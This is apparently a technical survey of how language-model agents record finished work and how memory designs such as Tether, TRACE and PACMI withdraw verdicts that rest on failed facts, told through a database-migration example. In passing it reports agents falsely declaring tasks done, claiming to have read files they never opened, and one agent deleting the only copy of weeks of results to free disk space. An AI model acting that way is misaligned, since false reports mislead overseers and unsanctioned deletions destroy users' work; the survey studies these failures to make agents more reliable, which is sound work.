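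Links make it easy to find the damaged parts of a plan, but repairing them can still be hard. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, modifying a plan while keeping as much of it as possible can be harder than planning from scratch.

### What agents write down now

Language-model agents keep looser records. Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude 4 models recommends using a structured file for test results, free text for progress notes, and the version-control system Git to log changes. Many agents also rely on summaries of their own context and on reports from sub-agents.

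| Record | What it keeps about a finished step | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | A name and a tick | The evidence, and which steps need the result |
| Progress notes | A short account of the work | The tool output |
| Git history | The exact changes to files, with dates and messages | Changes outside the repository, such as rows in a database |
| Context summary | The model's account of earlier work | Most of the raw results |
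| Sub-agent report | A conclusion | The work that led to it |

Of these, Git provides the strongest evidence because the agent can check a claim about code against the code itself. In the migration, however, Git could show that somebody changed the billing job's settings but not that 600 orders were missing.

Even a structured file can contain derived records. The sample in Anthropic's guide gives each test a status and also stores totals, such as 150 passing out of 200. If a later session changes one test to "failing", the total stays at 150 until somebody updates it.

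### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes a harness for building web applications over many sessions. One problem it addresses is that an agent in a later session would see that some features existed and declare the whole job done. In the first session, the agent therefore expands the user's request into a list of features, all marked as failing. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries. Each entry has a category, a description, test steps, and a field called "passes".

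The Japanese tutorial *【実装編】長時間稼働AIエージェントをPythonで作る* reproduces the prompts from Anthropic's sample code. Every session after the first starts with an empty context and does roughly the following:

1. Read the specification, feature list, progress notes and recent Git history.
2. Retest one or two passing features that are central to the application. If anything is wrong, set "passes" back to false and fix it before starting new work.
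3. Build the most important feature that is still failing.
4. Test it in a browser by clicking and typing as a user would.
5. Set "passes" to true, commit the code and update the notes.

The agent that built the feature also tests it and changes the mark. The prompt forbids the agent to alter any other field and calls removing or editing a feature "catastrophic". Only the prompt enforces these rules, because the sample code screens shell commands but lets the agent edit any file in the project. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON because models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown.

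The prompts also conflict on reopening features. The first session's prompt allows a mark to change only from false to true, while the prompt for later sessions calls for resetting a broken feature. Later sessions can therefore reopen a feature, but the reset affects only that one. If sending a message breaks in a chat application, "a user can edit a sent message" still counts as passing, because the entries have no field that connects the two features.

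An agent that retests a couple of features at a time may take a long time to find such a problem. Swanson (2026), in *coding_prompt.template.md*, adapts Anthropic's prompt and adds a tool that returns up to three random passing features. With 150 features passing, a particular broken feature has a 2% chance of being in each draw, so the agent would take 50 sessions on average to retest it. Swanson's prompt also forbids the agent to list all the features. If a feature needs another one first, the agent must build the missing one as part of the same job. The feature list has no place to record that dependency.

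The stored test steps partly make up for this, because any later session can repeat them and get fresh evidence. This works well for a web application, where a test can usually run again, but less well for a migration, because nobody can check the old table after the agent has dropped it.

Anthropic's next harness, from March 2026, has a different agent decide whether work is finished. A planner expands the request, a generator builds one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tests the running application. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what "done" means. One sprint, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. If the work falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

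This makes a false mark less likely, but the agreement covers one sprint at a time and doesn't record which earlier results the sprint relies on. With a stronger model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. In a test on a music program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Checking at the end is cheaper, but the generator in that test had worked for over two hours before the evaluator ran, and anything it had built on a false assumption would also have needed checking.

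### How a tick outlives its evidence

In *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, a developer describes a task that stopped when it reached its turn limit. The agent had written most of the code and ticked most of its to-do list, but it had committed nothing because it had been told to wait until the tests passed. The developer's tool, GZA, then deleted the working folder. When he resumed the task, the agent received a clean folder and a list with most items ticked. It put off one remaining item, ticked another and reported success after seven turns.

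The early ticks were true when the agent made them, because the code existed then. Deleting the folder removed a condition that the remaining steps needed, which is the kind of threat that causal links let a planner detect. GZA now commits unfinished work when a task fails, and it prompts an agent resuming a task to compare the list with the code before continuing. This second change applies PLANEX's rule of resuming from the state of the work rather than the ticks.

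He also found that resuming a task had overwritten the logs of the original run, so the evidence he needed to diagnose the failure was gone. GZA now treats each attempt as a new task with its own logs.

A summary can have the same effect without anybody deleting a file. Suppose the migration script returned exit code 0 but also printed "600 rows skipped" in the middle of a long output, and the agent overlooked it. The claim might then pass through these records:

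| Record | What it contains | What a reader could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Exit code 0, 600 rows skipped | The old and new tables |
| Agent's next message | All orders copied | The output just above it |
| Context summary | Migration complete | The full log, if the harness kept one |
| Task list | A tick beside "migrate orders" | Nothing named in the list |
| Handover file | The old table is no longer needed | Nothing named in the file |

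The summary omits the skipped rows, which a later session might have noticed in the full output. The claim also broadens from a statement about a script to permission to delete a table.

Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated work log that records what the agent tried, what bug the evaluator found, what the agent did about it, whether that worked, and the resulting state. If the entry for the copy also included the location of the full output, a later agent could find the skipped rows in one step.

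### Errors that follow errors

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and computer-use runs also had a label for every step. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

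These figures fit the idea that agents build on their errors, but they don't prove it. Rahman and colleagues observed existing runs rather than inserting errors, so the mistakes could also cluster because some stretches of work are harder. They had a model judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, but a second judge agreed only moderately with these judgments.

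After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. Noticing an error and repairing it were quite separate. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests helped them recover. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step was correct on its own, so the end of a run was a poor guide to what had gone wrong earlier.

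Rahman and colleagues then asked six leading models to find the first mistake. None found it in more than 26.8% of failed runs in software engineering or 32.3% in computer use. Scout, a small model they trained on labelled runs, did better than these much larger ones. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on the computer-use test Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing between attempts avoids the need for repair, but it requires disposable copies of the environment. A company can't let several agents migrate the same live database and then pick the best result.

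The first mistake can also differ from the first false claim. A step counts as a mistake in this study only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Believing M because of the exit code might therefore not count, and the first mistake might instead be the decision to delete the table without counting the rows. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

Even a correct answer identifies only a point in the run. If the agent discards everything after that point, it also loses the ledger check, even though that check did not depend on the copy.

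### Returning to a task that others have changed

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* quantifies the loss from discarding too much. In its example, a joint release needs a finished implementation and a valid audit, each independently in place with probability 1/2. The loss is 1/4 for a wrong decision about the implementation or the audit, and 1/2 for a wrong decision about the release. The agent has a correct plan, and then a notice invalidates the audit.

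If the agent keeps its plan, it is wrong about the audit half the time and about the release a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. If it resets everything, it gets both right but needlessly repeats a finished implementation half the time, for an expected loss of 1/8. If it changes only the audit and the release, it loses nothing. Whether keeping the plan or resetting everything is better depends on the loss from an error on each step. With losses of 0.6 for the implementation, 0.1 for the audit and 0.3 for the release, the expected loss would be 0.3 for resetting and only 0.125 for keeping the plan.

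*TRACE* (September 2026) describes a system that tries to make such selective changes when an agent rejoins a team. TRACE saves a checkpoint when the agent leaves. When the agent returns, TRACE combines the checkpoint with a record of what changed in the meantime and proceeds as follows:

1. Remove items that the record explicitly revokes, replaces or marks as expired.
2. Scan broadly for events that might have changed something a remaining item depends on, and pair each event with that item.
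3. Have a verifier judge each pair and decide whether the event really invalidates the item for the current task.
4. Check that each surviving item is current, relevant, open to this agent, and traceable to a source.
5. Select a limited set that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If no set covers them, block the return or start the agent afresh.

The agent receives only this selection, which TRACE calls a Return View. TRACE withholds the agent's private notes until the end and restores a note only if the shared item it came from is in the view. TRACE withdraws rejected items rather than deleting them, so they can remain in an archive.

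The team tested TRACE with three models, in episodes where one agent left and four others changed the shared state. On ManBench-Return, which involves conflicting information passed between agents, TRACE kept 92.6–98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid information. Agents that started with an empty memory rejected all the invalid information but kept none of the valid information. They were still slightly more accurate overall than agents using TRACE with two of the three models, which suggests that agents could answer most of the questions without their old memories.

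TRACE helped most on STALE's Type II conflicts, where a change in one fact affects another. It scored between 52.3% and 88.8% overall, 18.5 to 27.5 points above the best of five simpler methods, and used about 2.3 times as many tokens. CUPMem, which looks for affected records when new information arrives, scored 80.6% on a subset of these cases, compared with TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates explicitly replaced old facts.

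Suppose an agent in the migration leaves with "drop the old table" on its list, and a colleague counts the rows while the agent is away. The scan could pair the count with that item, and the verifier could reject the item even though the count includes nothing about dropping a table. If nobody counts the rows, the scan has no event to pair with the item, and the agent gets its permission back. The source check in step 4 doesn't help, because it only establishes where a statement came from, not whether the statement is true.

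### Why agents seldom write causal links

A task list usually names activities, while a causal-link plan also names the conditions that those activities make true. "Migrate orders" could mean that the script ran, that it returned no error, or that every row arrived. Dropping the table requires that every row arrived, but a tick doesn't show which of the three the agent checked. The list also orders the steps without giving reasons, so a later agent can't tell whether step 3 needs step 2 or merely comes after it.

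Some task files include more. *Coding Agent Extension Worker*, a set of instructions for one coding project, refers to a file that lists each feature's preconditions, expected behaviour and verification steps. This is close to a STRIPS description. Turning it into causal links would still require matching each precondition to the feature that satisfies it, which is difficult when both are free text.

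STRIPS could work out such connections because the robot had only a few actions and its programmers had described them all in advance. A coding agent can run almost any command, and one command can have effects that nobody listed. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent short of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of results from weeks of computation. No plan for the agent's task would have included a link protecting that folder.

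The agent also discovers much of the work as it goes. For example, it may not learn that a billing job reads the old table until it searches the code for the table's name. Anthropic's newer planner deliberately leaves out technical detail, because a wrong detail in the specification could spread to everything built from it. Prabaker and Wilson report that the earlier harness fixed hundreds of features at the start, which could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. A full set of causal links written on the first day would have the same weakness.

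But an agent can write a link later, when it is about to rely on a result. Just before dropping the table, it knows which table it means and why it believes the table is no longer needed. It could then record that the drop needs "all orders copied", that the copy step supposedly achieved this, and that the only evidence is an exit code.

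## Tether: storing what each verdict rests on

An agent that records its reasons as it works still needs a mechanism to look them up when one of them fails. Tether, a memory design introduced in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang et al., October 2026), provides one for the verdicts of a verification tool.

### A failure announced far from its effects

One of their test histories begins with a user pasting a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. According to the list, the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, and the key onyx v4 signs that model. The agent checks all three, they pass, and its memory records this. In session 23, the user shares a security advisory that onyx v4 has been revoked. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

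The memory gives the agent only the records that best match the request, about ten in the main tests. These include the passing verdict on grouse but nothing about onyx. Processing the advisory didn't bring up grouse either, because the advisory names only the key. Every record was true when the agent wrote it, but publishing grouse is now a mistake.

Whether a version passes depends on everything beneath it:

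pass(*v*) = own(*v*) and pass(*u*₁) and … and pass(*u*ₙ)

Here own(*v*) is true if nothing has gone wrong with version *v* itself, and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the versions that *v* directly rests on. All of these can change over time. The distance of a failing version is the number of links from it to the nearest version for which own is false, so onyx is at distance 0, aspen at 1 and grouse at 2.

Wang and colleagues then make what they call the locality observation. Suppose two memories differ only in that one records the revocation of onyx. A request to publish grouse retrieves the same records from both, none of them about onyx. If the memory presents records exactly as stored, the agent receives the same input in both cases and makes the same decision, though grouse should be published in only one of them. The agent can get both right only by checking grouse again, which is the work the memory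 was supposed to save.

A more capable model would not help, because it would receive the same ten records. The memory has to either change the verdict it presents or bring in the missing records. An agent could perhaps find the missing records itself by searching its memory for grouse, then aspen, then onyx, but the agents in these tests had no tool for searching memory.

Missing records were the main problem in practice, though not the only one. Wang and colleagues counted the cases in which an agent with a plain memory of facts saw an outdated passing verdict and decided without a check. The agent published 645 of 657 failing objects when it had no record of the failed ancestor, and still published 199 of 318 when it had one.

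*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) found both weaknesses in six other memory systems. In its tests, simulated users stated a rule, such as which medicine to take if a health condition changed, and later reported the change. The systems gave the correct new value 3% of the time on average. When the old answer had become uncertain and no rule supplied a new one, they recognised the uncertainty 1% of the time. Retrieving up to 40 records didn't help with the new values, and neither did giving the whole conversation to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

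### How Tether works

Tether stores two kinds of record. A fact record is one sentence, such as "library grouse v2 uses model aspen v3". A check record holds the tool's verdict on one exact version. The verdict is true (the version passed), false (it failed) or null (unsettled). The record's `derived_from` field lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on.

After each session, a model called the writer receives the transcript, including the raw tool results, and some related records from the store. It then adds, updates or removes records. The transcript in which grouse passed also contains the bill of materials, so the writer can copy the link from grouse to aspen when it records the pass. It may record a pass only if the tool returned one, even if it infers that the object should pass.

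When a new request arrives, a program does the following before the agent reads anything:

1. Mark a version as bad if its own check record is false or null, or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object.
2. Follow the `derived_from` links from each passing verdict, through the whole store.
3. If the links lead to a bad version, present that verdict as null.

In the example, the writer marks onyx as failed after session 23. In session 29 the program follows the links from grouse to aspen to onyx and presents grouse's verdict as unsettled. The agent runs a check, learns that grouse fails, and holds it back. The search needs no model call and takes about 0.07 milliseconds.

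Under Tether, the agent never sees the links or learns why a verdict is unsettled. Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the verdicts unchanged and showing the agent the records upstream of each one, so that it had to work out the effects of a failure itself. That agent ran slightly fewer checks but published 2.6% of the objects with an upstream failure, compared with 0.3% under Tether, and its prompts were about 55% longer.

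Tether also works out which verdicts to withdraw each time they are read, and never stores the withdrawals. If onyx later passes a new check, the verdicts on aspen and grouse return automatically, much as beliefs return in Doyle's program. In a variant that stored the withdrawn verdicts as null, unsafe publication rose to 2.0%. Later writers read those nulls as if a session had stated them, changed 53 back to passing, and more often left a failed object marked as passing.

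Unlike Doyle's program, Tether can't represent alternative support. Each verdict has one list, and everything on it must hold. That is correct for the pass rule, but in the migration Tether would withdraw T, the monthly total, as soon as either the billing job or the ledger failed.

### The newer-version trigger

Tether treats any higher version as a reason to check again, because it can't identify which version changes are harmless. If somebody registers aspen v4, Tether withdraws the verdict on grouse v2 even though grouse still uses aspen v3 and aspen v3 still passes. If grouse is checked again, the new verdict lasts only until the next read, when Tether withdraws it because aspen v4 is still on record. In the main test, this trigger withdrew 9.6% of the passing records about versions that still passed. These withdrawals caused extra checks but no unsafe publications.

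The trigger also prevented errors by Tether in a test with real data, partly because of how the test was set up. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 advisories about Go modules, using real libraries that required the affected versions. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether published none of the objects that rested on an affected module, while the plain fact memory published 62%. When the user only mentioned the advisory while asking for something else, the writer usually failed to mark the affected versions, because the advisory gave only a range of version numbers. Tether still published none of the dependent objects, but only because each test world already contained the module's repaired version, which had triggered withdrawals before the advisory arrived. Without the trigger, Tether published 54% of them. The trigger added 0.18 checks per object before any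 advisory appeared.

Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, found that a change in code is a poor guide to whether claims about that code have become false. Anand used old tests from Python libraries as the claims and ran them on the next version to see which had become false. A tool that tracks which lines of code each test runs flagged 87% of the newly false claims, but only about 41% of the claims it flagged were false. A quarter of the claims in that sample had become false. At the natural rate of under 2%, fewer than 4% of the tool's flags would have been right. A cheap language model asked whether a specific claim still held found 72% of the false claims, and 79% of its flags were right.

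Tether could use its links to find the verdicts that a new version might affect and then ask a model about each one. But the models in Anand's tests could read the code change, and a version number alone would give a model little to judge.

Another option is to tie a claim to the exact content that somebody checked, as OpenWiki does. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) stores each claim with a digest, a short code that changes if the checked content changes. That content can be as small as one table entry. In the paper's generated projects, withdrawing claims whenever a file changed would have cast doubt on about 88 of 96 program behaviours, though only about 17 were affected. With digests, aspen v4 would not cast doubt on a claim about aspen v3. But revoking a key doesn't change the key's content, so an agent would still need links to recorded failures.

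### Results on FALLOUT

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a program that generates artificial histories about software, research and manufacturing. In the main version, each history has 24 to 33 sessions. A simulated user who doesn't know the hypothesis writes the messages. An agent without memory then works through each history once, so every memory system receives the same record. Each failure occurs at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines. Usually the user passes on a notice that names only the failed object, but sometimes the failure emerges only when the agent runs a check.

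After some sessions, the user asks the agent to publish three to five objects. The agent can list the objects, check one, and publish it or hold it back. A check applies the full pass rule but never gives the reason for a failure.

The main test had 720 such requests covering 2,903 objects, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna acted as both writer and agent. It was told to reuse what was established in memory and to check only what wasn't. The table shows the percentage of failing objects that the agent published. "Facts only" is Tether without the links.

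| Memory | Object itself failed | One link away | Two links | Three or more | All with upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, checks everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Facts only | 1.2 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 0.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 0.83 |
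| Tether | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

With facts only, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 objects with an upstream failure. With Tether, it published four of them and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. The saving came from unaffected objects, which it checked an average of 0.15 times each.

A-MEM and Graphiti (the engine behind Zep) look fairly safe in the table mainly because the agent didn't rely on them. It checked most objects even before anything had failed. In a smaller test where the agent was told to trust passing records, it published 37% of the objects that had an upstream failure when using A-MEM and 26% when using Graphiti. With Mem0 it checked less and published far more failing objects.

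A much simpler method, a global flush, withdraws every passing verdict recorded before the latest failure. It was as safe as Tether for upstream failures but needed 32% more checks, because the agent had to recheck nearly every unaffected object. The gap would probably be wider in real use, because FALLOUT's failures come late and close together, whereas a steady stream of failures would keep clearing the memory. A narrower flush, limited to objects that shared a recorded fact with the failed one, worked well for objects one link away but let through 46% to 57% of failing objects further away.

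The 62% for plain facts partly reflects the instruction to reuse memory. On a smaller, software-only version of FALLOUT, the agent published 40.5% of objects with an upstream failure when it had no such instruction, 66.5% with the usual one, and 89.5% when ordered to trust memory. With Tether, the figure never exceeded 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that, despite its extra model use, Tether uses fewer tokens overall than checking everything once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. It would therefore suit an hour-long test suite better than a quick look at a folder.

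### What happens when links are missing

In the main test, users asked for an object to be verified and stated what it depended on in the same message. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which some of this information came in a separate session.

| When the user stated the relations | True links recorded | Objects with upstream failure published |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
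| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

If the relations came before the verdict, the writer had to find them among the records retrieved for the session. It copied all 274 links whose facts had been retrieved and none of the other 52. If the relations came after the verdict, the writer had to add them to a verdict already in the store, and it often didn't. Its instructions were to update a record when the record's standing changed, and learning what a verdict rests on doesn't change the verdict's standing.

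The agent published one of 370 failing objects when every link in the chain was present, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The store held most of the missing information as ordinary fact records, so Wang and colleagues suggest attaching the links to those records instead. Real work will often resemble the harder cases. In the migration, the agent might record the copy as complete and discover days later that another report reads the new table.

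Missing links are a greater risk in longer chains. If each link has a probability *p* of being missing, a chain of *d* links is broken with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. With one link in ten missing, a chain of three has a 27% chance of being broken. When Wang and colleagues deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of the links at random, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the objects with an upstream failure.

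False links did much less harm. Adding 20% more links, all false, doubled the checks per unaffected object to 0.30 but left safety unchanged. In Tether, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' ledger, a false link can't count as alternative support, so it can only cause Tether to withdraw more verdicts.

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) found the same asymmetry in a separate test, where a model extracted links from the records that an agent had read while planning. Each plan had about 15 decisions and counted as correct only if all of them were right after a change. Deleting about 30% of the links left no plan correct. Adding false links didn't reduce accuracy, though the agent had to review more decisions.

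Even without deletions, only 88% of plans were correct with one model and 73% with another, while recomputing everything gave at least 99% with both. One cause was that an agent could choose an eligible supplier without reading about the others. The links then recorded what supported the choice, but not where to find a replacement if that supplier became ineligible.

Tether also depends on the writer noticing failures. When the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was both writer and agent, it missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna. With Tether, it published 30% of the objects with an upstream failure and 24% of those that had failed themselves. With plain facts, it published only 9% of the second group. With A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0, it published almost no failing objects, because it checked nearly everything. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,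 a more capable writer, Tether was about as safe as A-MEM and Mem0 and used a third fewer checks.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking everything if links may be missing and publishing even one failing object would be unacceptable. A global flush uses fewer checks and doesn't depend on links. In the test with separate sessions, it used 0.85 checks per object and let through none of the 451 objects with an upstream failure. If there are too few checks for either method, Tether is a compromise. With a limit of half a check per object, the agent held back 5% of the unaffected objects with Tether and 39% with A-MEM, but it published more failing objects with Tether (7.3% against 2.7%).

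One configuration in *MEME* suggests that a strong model can keep links between facts in plain text. When Claude Opus 4.7 kept its notes in a single file, it wrote down what each fact depended on and updated the dependent facts when something changed. Jung and colleagues report that it gave the correct new value 32% of the time and recognised uncertainty 59% of the time, at about 70 times the usual cost. The same model did not help Mem0 or Graphiti, which lost the wording about dependencies when they split the text into separate facts.

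The dependencies are stated somewhere in all of these tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover unstated ones with StateGraph, which finds pairs of records that might be linked and uses a model to judge whether the later one would still hold if the earlier one failed. On 50 test cases, its search found only 62.5% of the true links. It still identified affected records better than CUPMem did, and its check for independent support reduced wrongful withdrawals. But the same model proposes and verifies the links, so it could make the same mistake in both steps. StateGraph is too unreliable to protect an irreversible action, given how much damage a few missing links did on FALLOUT.

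### Applying this to completion claims

The verdicts in FALLOUT came from a tool and were true when the writer recorded them. M, the claim that the script copied all the orders, was never true. The only tool result supporting it is an exit code.

Tether's ban on recording a pass by reasoning would give some protection, because an exit code is not a verdict on the copy. EA-Graph similarly bars any statement by a model from entering the memory as proven. Such rules could also catch claims with no tool result, like those in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where agents reported reading files they had never opened. Tether's writer has the raw tool results and could compare them with the report, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

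The ban applies only to check records, though, so the writer could still store M as a fact, along with B (the billing job may read the new table) and D (the agent may drop the old one). Fact records have no links and no verdict to withdraw, so Tether would present D unchanged even after somebody counted the rows. To handle completion claims, Tether would need links on every conclusion an agent might act on, including permissions and ticked steps.

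With those links in place, withdrawal would work the same way whether M had expired or had never been true. But someone would first have to discover the problem, and there is no advisory when a script skips 600 orders. A null verdict also doesn't show which of the two happened, so the agent can't tell from it which past actions need repair. Tether leaves that repair to other systems.

FALLOUT's agent can also settle any doubtful verdict with a single check, because the tool always returns the right answer. No tool returns a verdict on D, so the agent would have to count the rows in both tables and work out again whether dropping the old one is safe. If it has already dropped the old table, it may no longer be able to count that table's rows. Hsu and colleagues mark a claim "unprovable" when its support has changed and the new content is unavailable. If M had a similar status, an agent in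 a later session would know that the question is still open and that rerunning the old check can't answer it.

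## PACMI and related designs: grading memories that depend on a changed fact

Tether withdraws a verdict whenever anything it depends on fails. That suits a tool that returns pass or fail, but most of an agent's memory is ordinary text, such as facts, plans and permissions. Some of this text stays useful after a fact it depends on changes. PACMI, a memory design that Wang, Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore gives each record one of four grades.

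### Two kinds of link and four states

PACMI's links run from a record to whatever depends on it. A "supports" link leads to a claim, and a "used-by" link leads to a decision or plan. When new evidence arrives, PACMI does the following:

1. Pick up to six existing memories that resemble the evidence.
2. Ask a language model how the evidence relates to each one (for example, whether it updates, contradicts or merely refines the memory), and check the answers against fixed rules.
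3. Mark any memory that the evidence directly replaces as superseded.
4. Follow the links onward, and give each record they reach the state that goes with the type of link.
5. If several paths reach the same record, keep the stronger state.

This table lists the states from weakest to strongest. Each number is the amount PACMI adds to a record's score when it ranks memories for a question.

| State | How a record gets it | Question about the present | Question about the past | In the migration |
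|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing has changed it | +0.12 | +0.04 | L, V |
| Needs verification | Through a supports link | +0.04 | +0.04 | B, T |
| Historical only | Through a used-by link | −0.10 | +0.12 | D |
| Superseded | New evidence replaces it | −0.22 | +0.12 | M |

In the migration, somebody counts the rows and finds only 9,400 of the 10,000 orders (V). V replaces M, the claim that the script copied them all. M supports B, the claim that the billing job may read the new table, so B needs verification. D, permission to drop the old table, is a decision that used M, so it becomes historical only. If D also had a supports link from B, it would still be historical only, because that is the stronger state. B and D lost the same support, but their states differ because an agent can recheck a claim but has to make a decision again.

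T, the claim that the monthly total is right, rests on B and separately on L, a check against the ledger. PACMI still marks T as needing verification, because it follows the link from B without checking whether T has other support, and a link from an active record can't lower T's state. Doyle's program would keep T in because of its second justification. Here PACMI's mistake only causes an unnecessary check, but a decision in T's position would become historical only.

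M poses a more serious problem. If a memory has an incoming link from another memory, PACMI treats it as a downstream record and doesn't let new evidence supersede it directly. M rests on R, the exit code of 0. If the agent has stored R as a memory that supports M, V can't supersede M. V doesn't contradict R either, because the script did return 0, so M, B and D all stay active. The rule works for a fact that a user states directly, like a home address, but a well-documented completion claim always rests on evidence such as R.

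### Why PACMI ranks records and keeps old ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system for text. They replaced the labels "in" and "out" because an agent's memory ranks records rather than admitting or rejecting them, and they wanted a label that could raise or lower a record's rank. They also wanted to keep superseded records, which may correctly answer questions about the past.

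Ranking alone is weak protection against a dangerous record. Suppose the agent asks whether it may drop the old table, and the similarity to this question is 0.80 for D and 0.40 for V. D scores 0.70 after its penalty. V scores 0.58 with its bonus for new evidence, and at most 0.67 with the other bonuses, so D still ranks first. The agent sees D's label, "historical only", but the answering prompt doesn't define the labels.

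The other memory systems, which *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines, offer less. By default, they rank records by similarity alone and pass only the text to the agent, so marking a record as revoked has no effect unless the application filters on the mark.

PACMI also has a premise check, in which a model compares each question with the superseded facts. If the question assumes one of them, PACMI adds a correction to the prompt. This would catch "now that the script has copied all the orders, what is left to clean up?" But the check covers only superseded records, so it could miss a question that assumes D, such as "since we may drop the old table, which command should I run?"

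The case for keeping old records is strong. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared PACMI with a method that rewrites memories in place. That method identified every directly outdated record but failed 58 of 100 questions about the past. In one case, it had changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist and could no longer identify the previous one. Keeping old records is also less new than it sounds, since Doyle's program kept beliefs after labelling them "out".

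Unlike an old address, a false completion claim was never true. But if someone asks whether the script had copied all the orders by Monday night, PACMI raises M's rank as it would for an old address, so M looks like a correct answer about Monday. The software has an extra state for contradicted records and another that excludes a record from retrieval, but the published tests use neither.

### What the 300 questions measured

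The benchmark has 100 cases about topics such as a user's profile, finances or projects. Each case has six memories and one new piece of evidence. The first memory supports the second, the third is a decision that uses the second, and the other three should stay active. Three questions follow, one about the present, one that assumes the outdated fact, and one about the past.

PACMI assigned every state correctly, but this shows only that the software follows its own rules. Annotators had supplied the links, and the correct states along the chain were "superseded", "needs verification" and "historical only" in every case. No case had a downstream record that should have stayed active, so the benchmark couldn't detect PACMI's mistake with T.

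The answers are better evidence. PACMI got 3 of the 300 questions wrong, compared with 29 for a method modelled on A-MEM, and the whole difference came from questions that assumed the outdated fact. Without its premise check, PACMI answered 83% correctly, below the A-MEM-style method's 90%.

Propagation along the links mattered much less. When Wang, Liu and colleagues turned it off, errors rose from 3 to 11, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The two versions had no errors in common, so some of the difference may be noise. The researchers point out that the agent saw five records from a store of only seven, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. Most of their published examples also concern the changed fact rather than a decision based on it.

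Retinraj's workflow test suggests that propagation matters more when the agent has to maintain a whole plan. On 30 workflows, following links all the way from the changed fact produced a fully correct plan 88.3% of the time with one model and 70.8% with another. Reviewing only the decisions directly linked to that fact produced one 9.2% of the time with both models. The test left decisions unchanged unless they were selected for review, so any stale decision the search missed made the plan wrong.

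### Testing each link by imagining it gone

StateGraph, from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, addresses both gaps in PACMI, which needs its links supplied and does not check whether a memory has other support. A language model proposes links between records using cues such as a shared task, a tool call that turned one record into another, or words like "because". For each link, it then checks whether the second record would still hold without the first.

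If the second record would fail, the link is strict. If the first record contributes but the second might survive without it, the link is weak. If the second record would be unaffected, StateGraph discards the link. When a record later fails, StateGraph applies these rules to its dependents:

| Link | Other support survives | No other support |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Stays current | Becomes stale, or needs working out again |
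| Weak | Stays current | Becomes uncertain |

In the migration, B and D depend strictly on M, so both lose their status, and StateGraph would return a pending table drop for replanning. T stays current because L still supports it. This is correct, provided the model identifies L as independent.

Either source alone is enough to support T, so both of its links are graded weak. If the ledger check later fails too, T loses its remaining source and becomes uncertain. But StateGraph doesn't follow links beyond a record it reached through a weak link, so a report based only on T would stay current unless something else prompted a review. Doyle's program would label both T and the report "out".

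Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote 50 cases, called StateChangeBench, to test StateGraph. In one case, a courier label depends on an order's address, a Thursday delivery estimate depends on the label, and an unsent email depends on the estimate. The user then changes the address. StateGraph correctly withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, and kept an unrelated record of a handwritten gift note.

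The table shows how well different versions identified the downstream records to withdraw, with F1 again combining recall and precision.

| Version | F1 | Valid records wrongly withdrawn | Invalid records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 79.5% | 5.2% | 10.8% |
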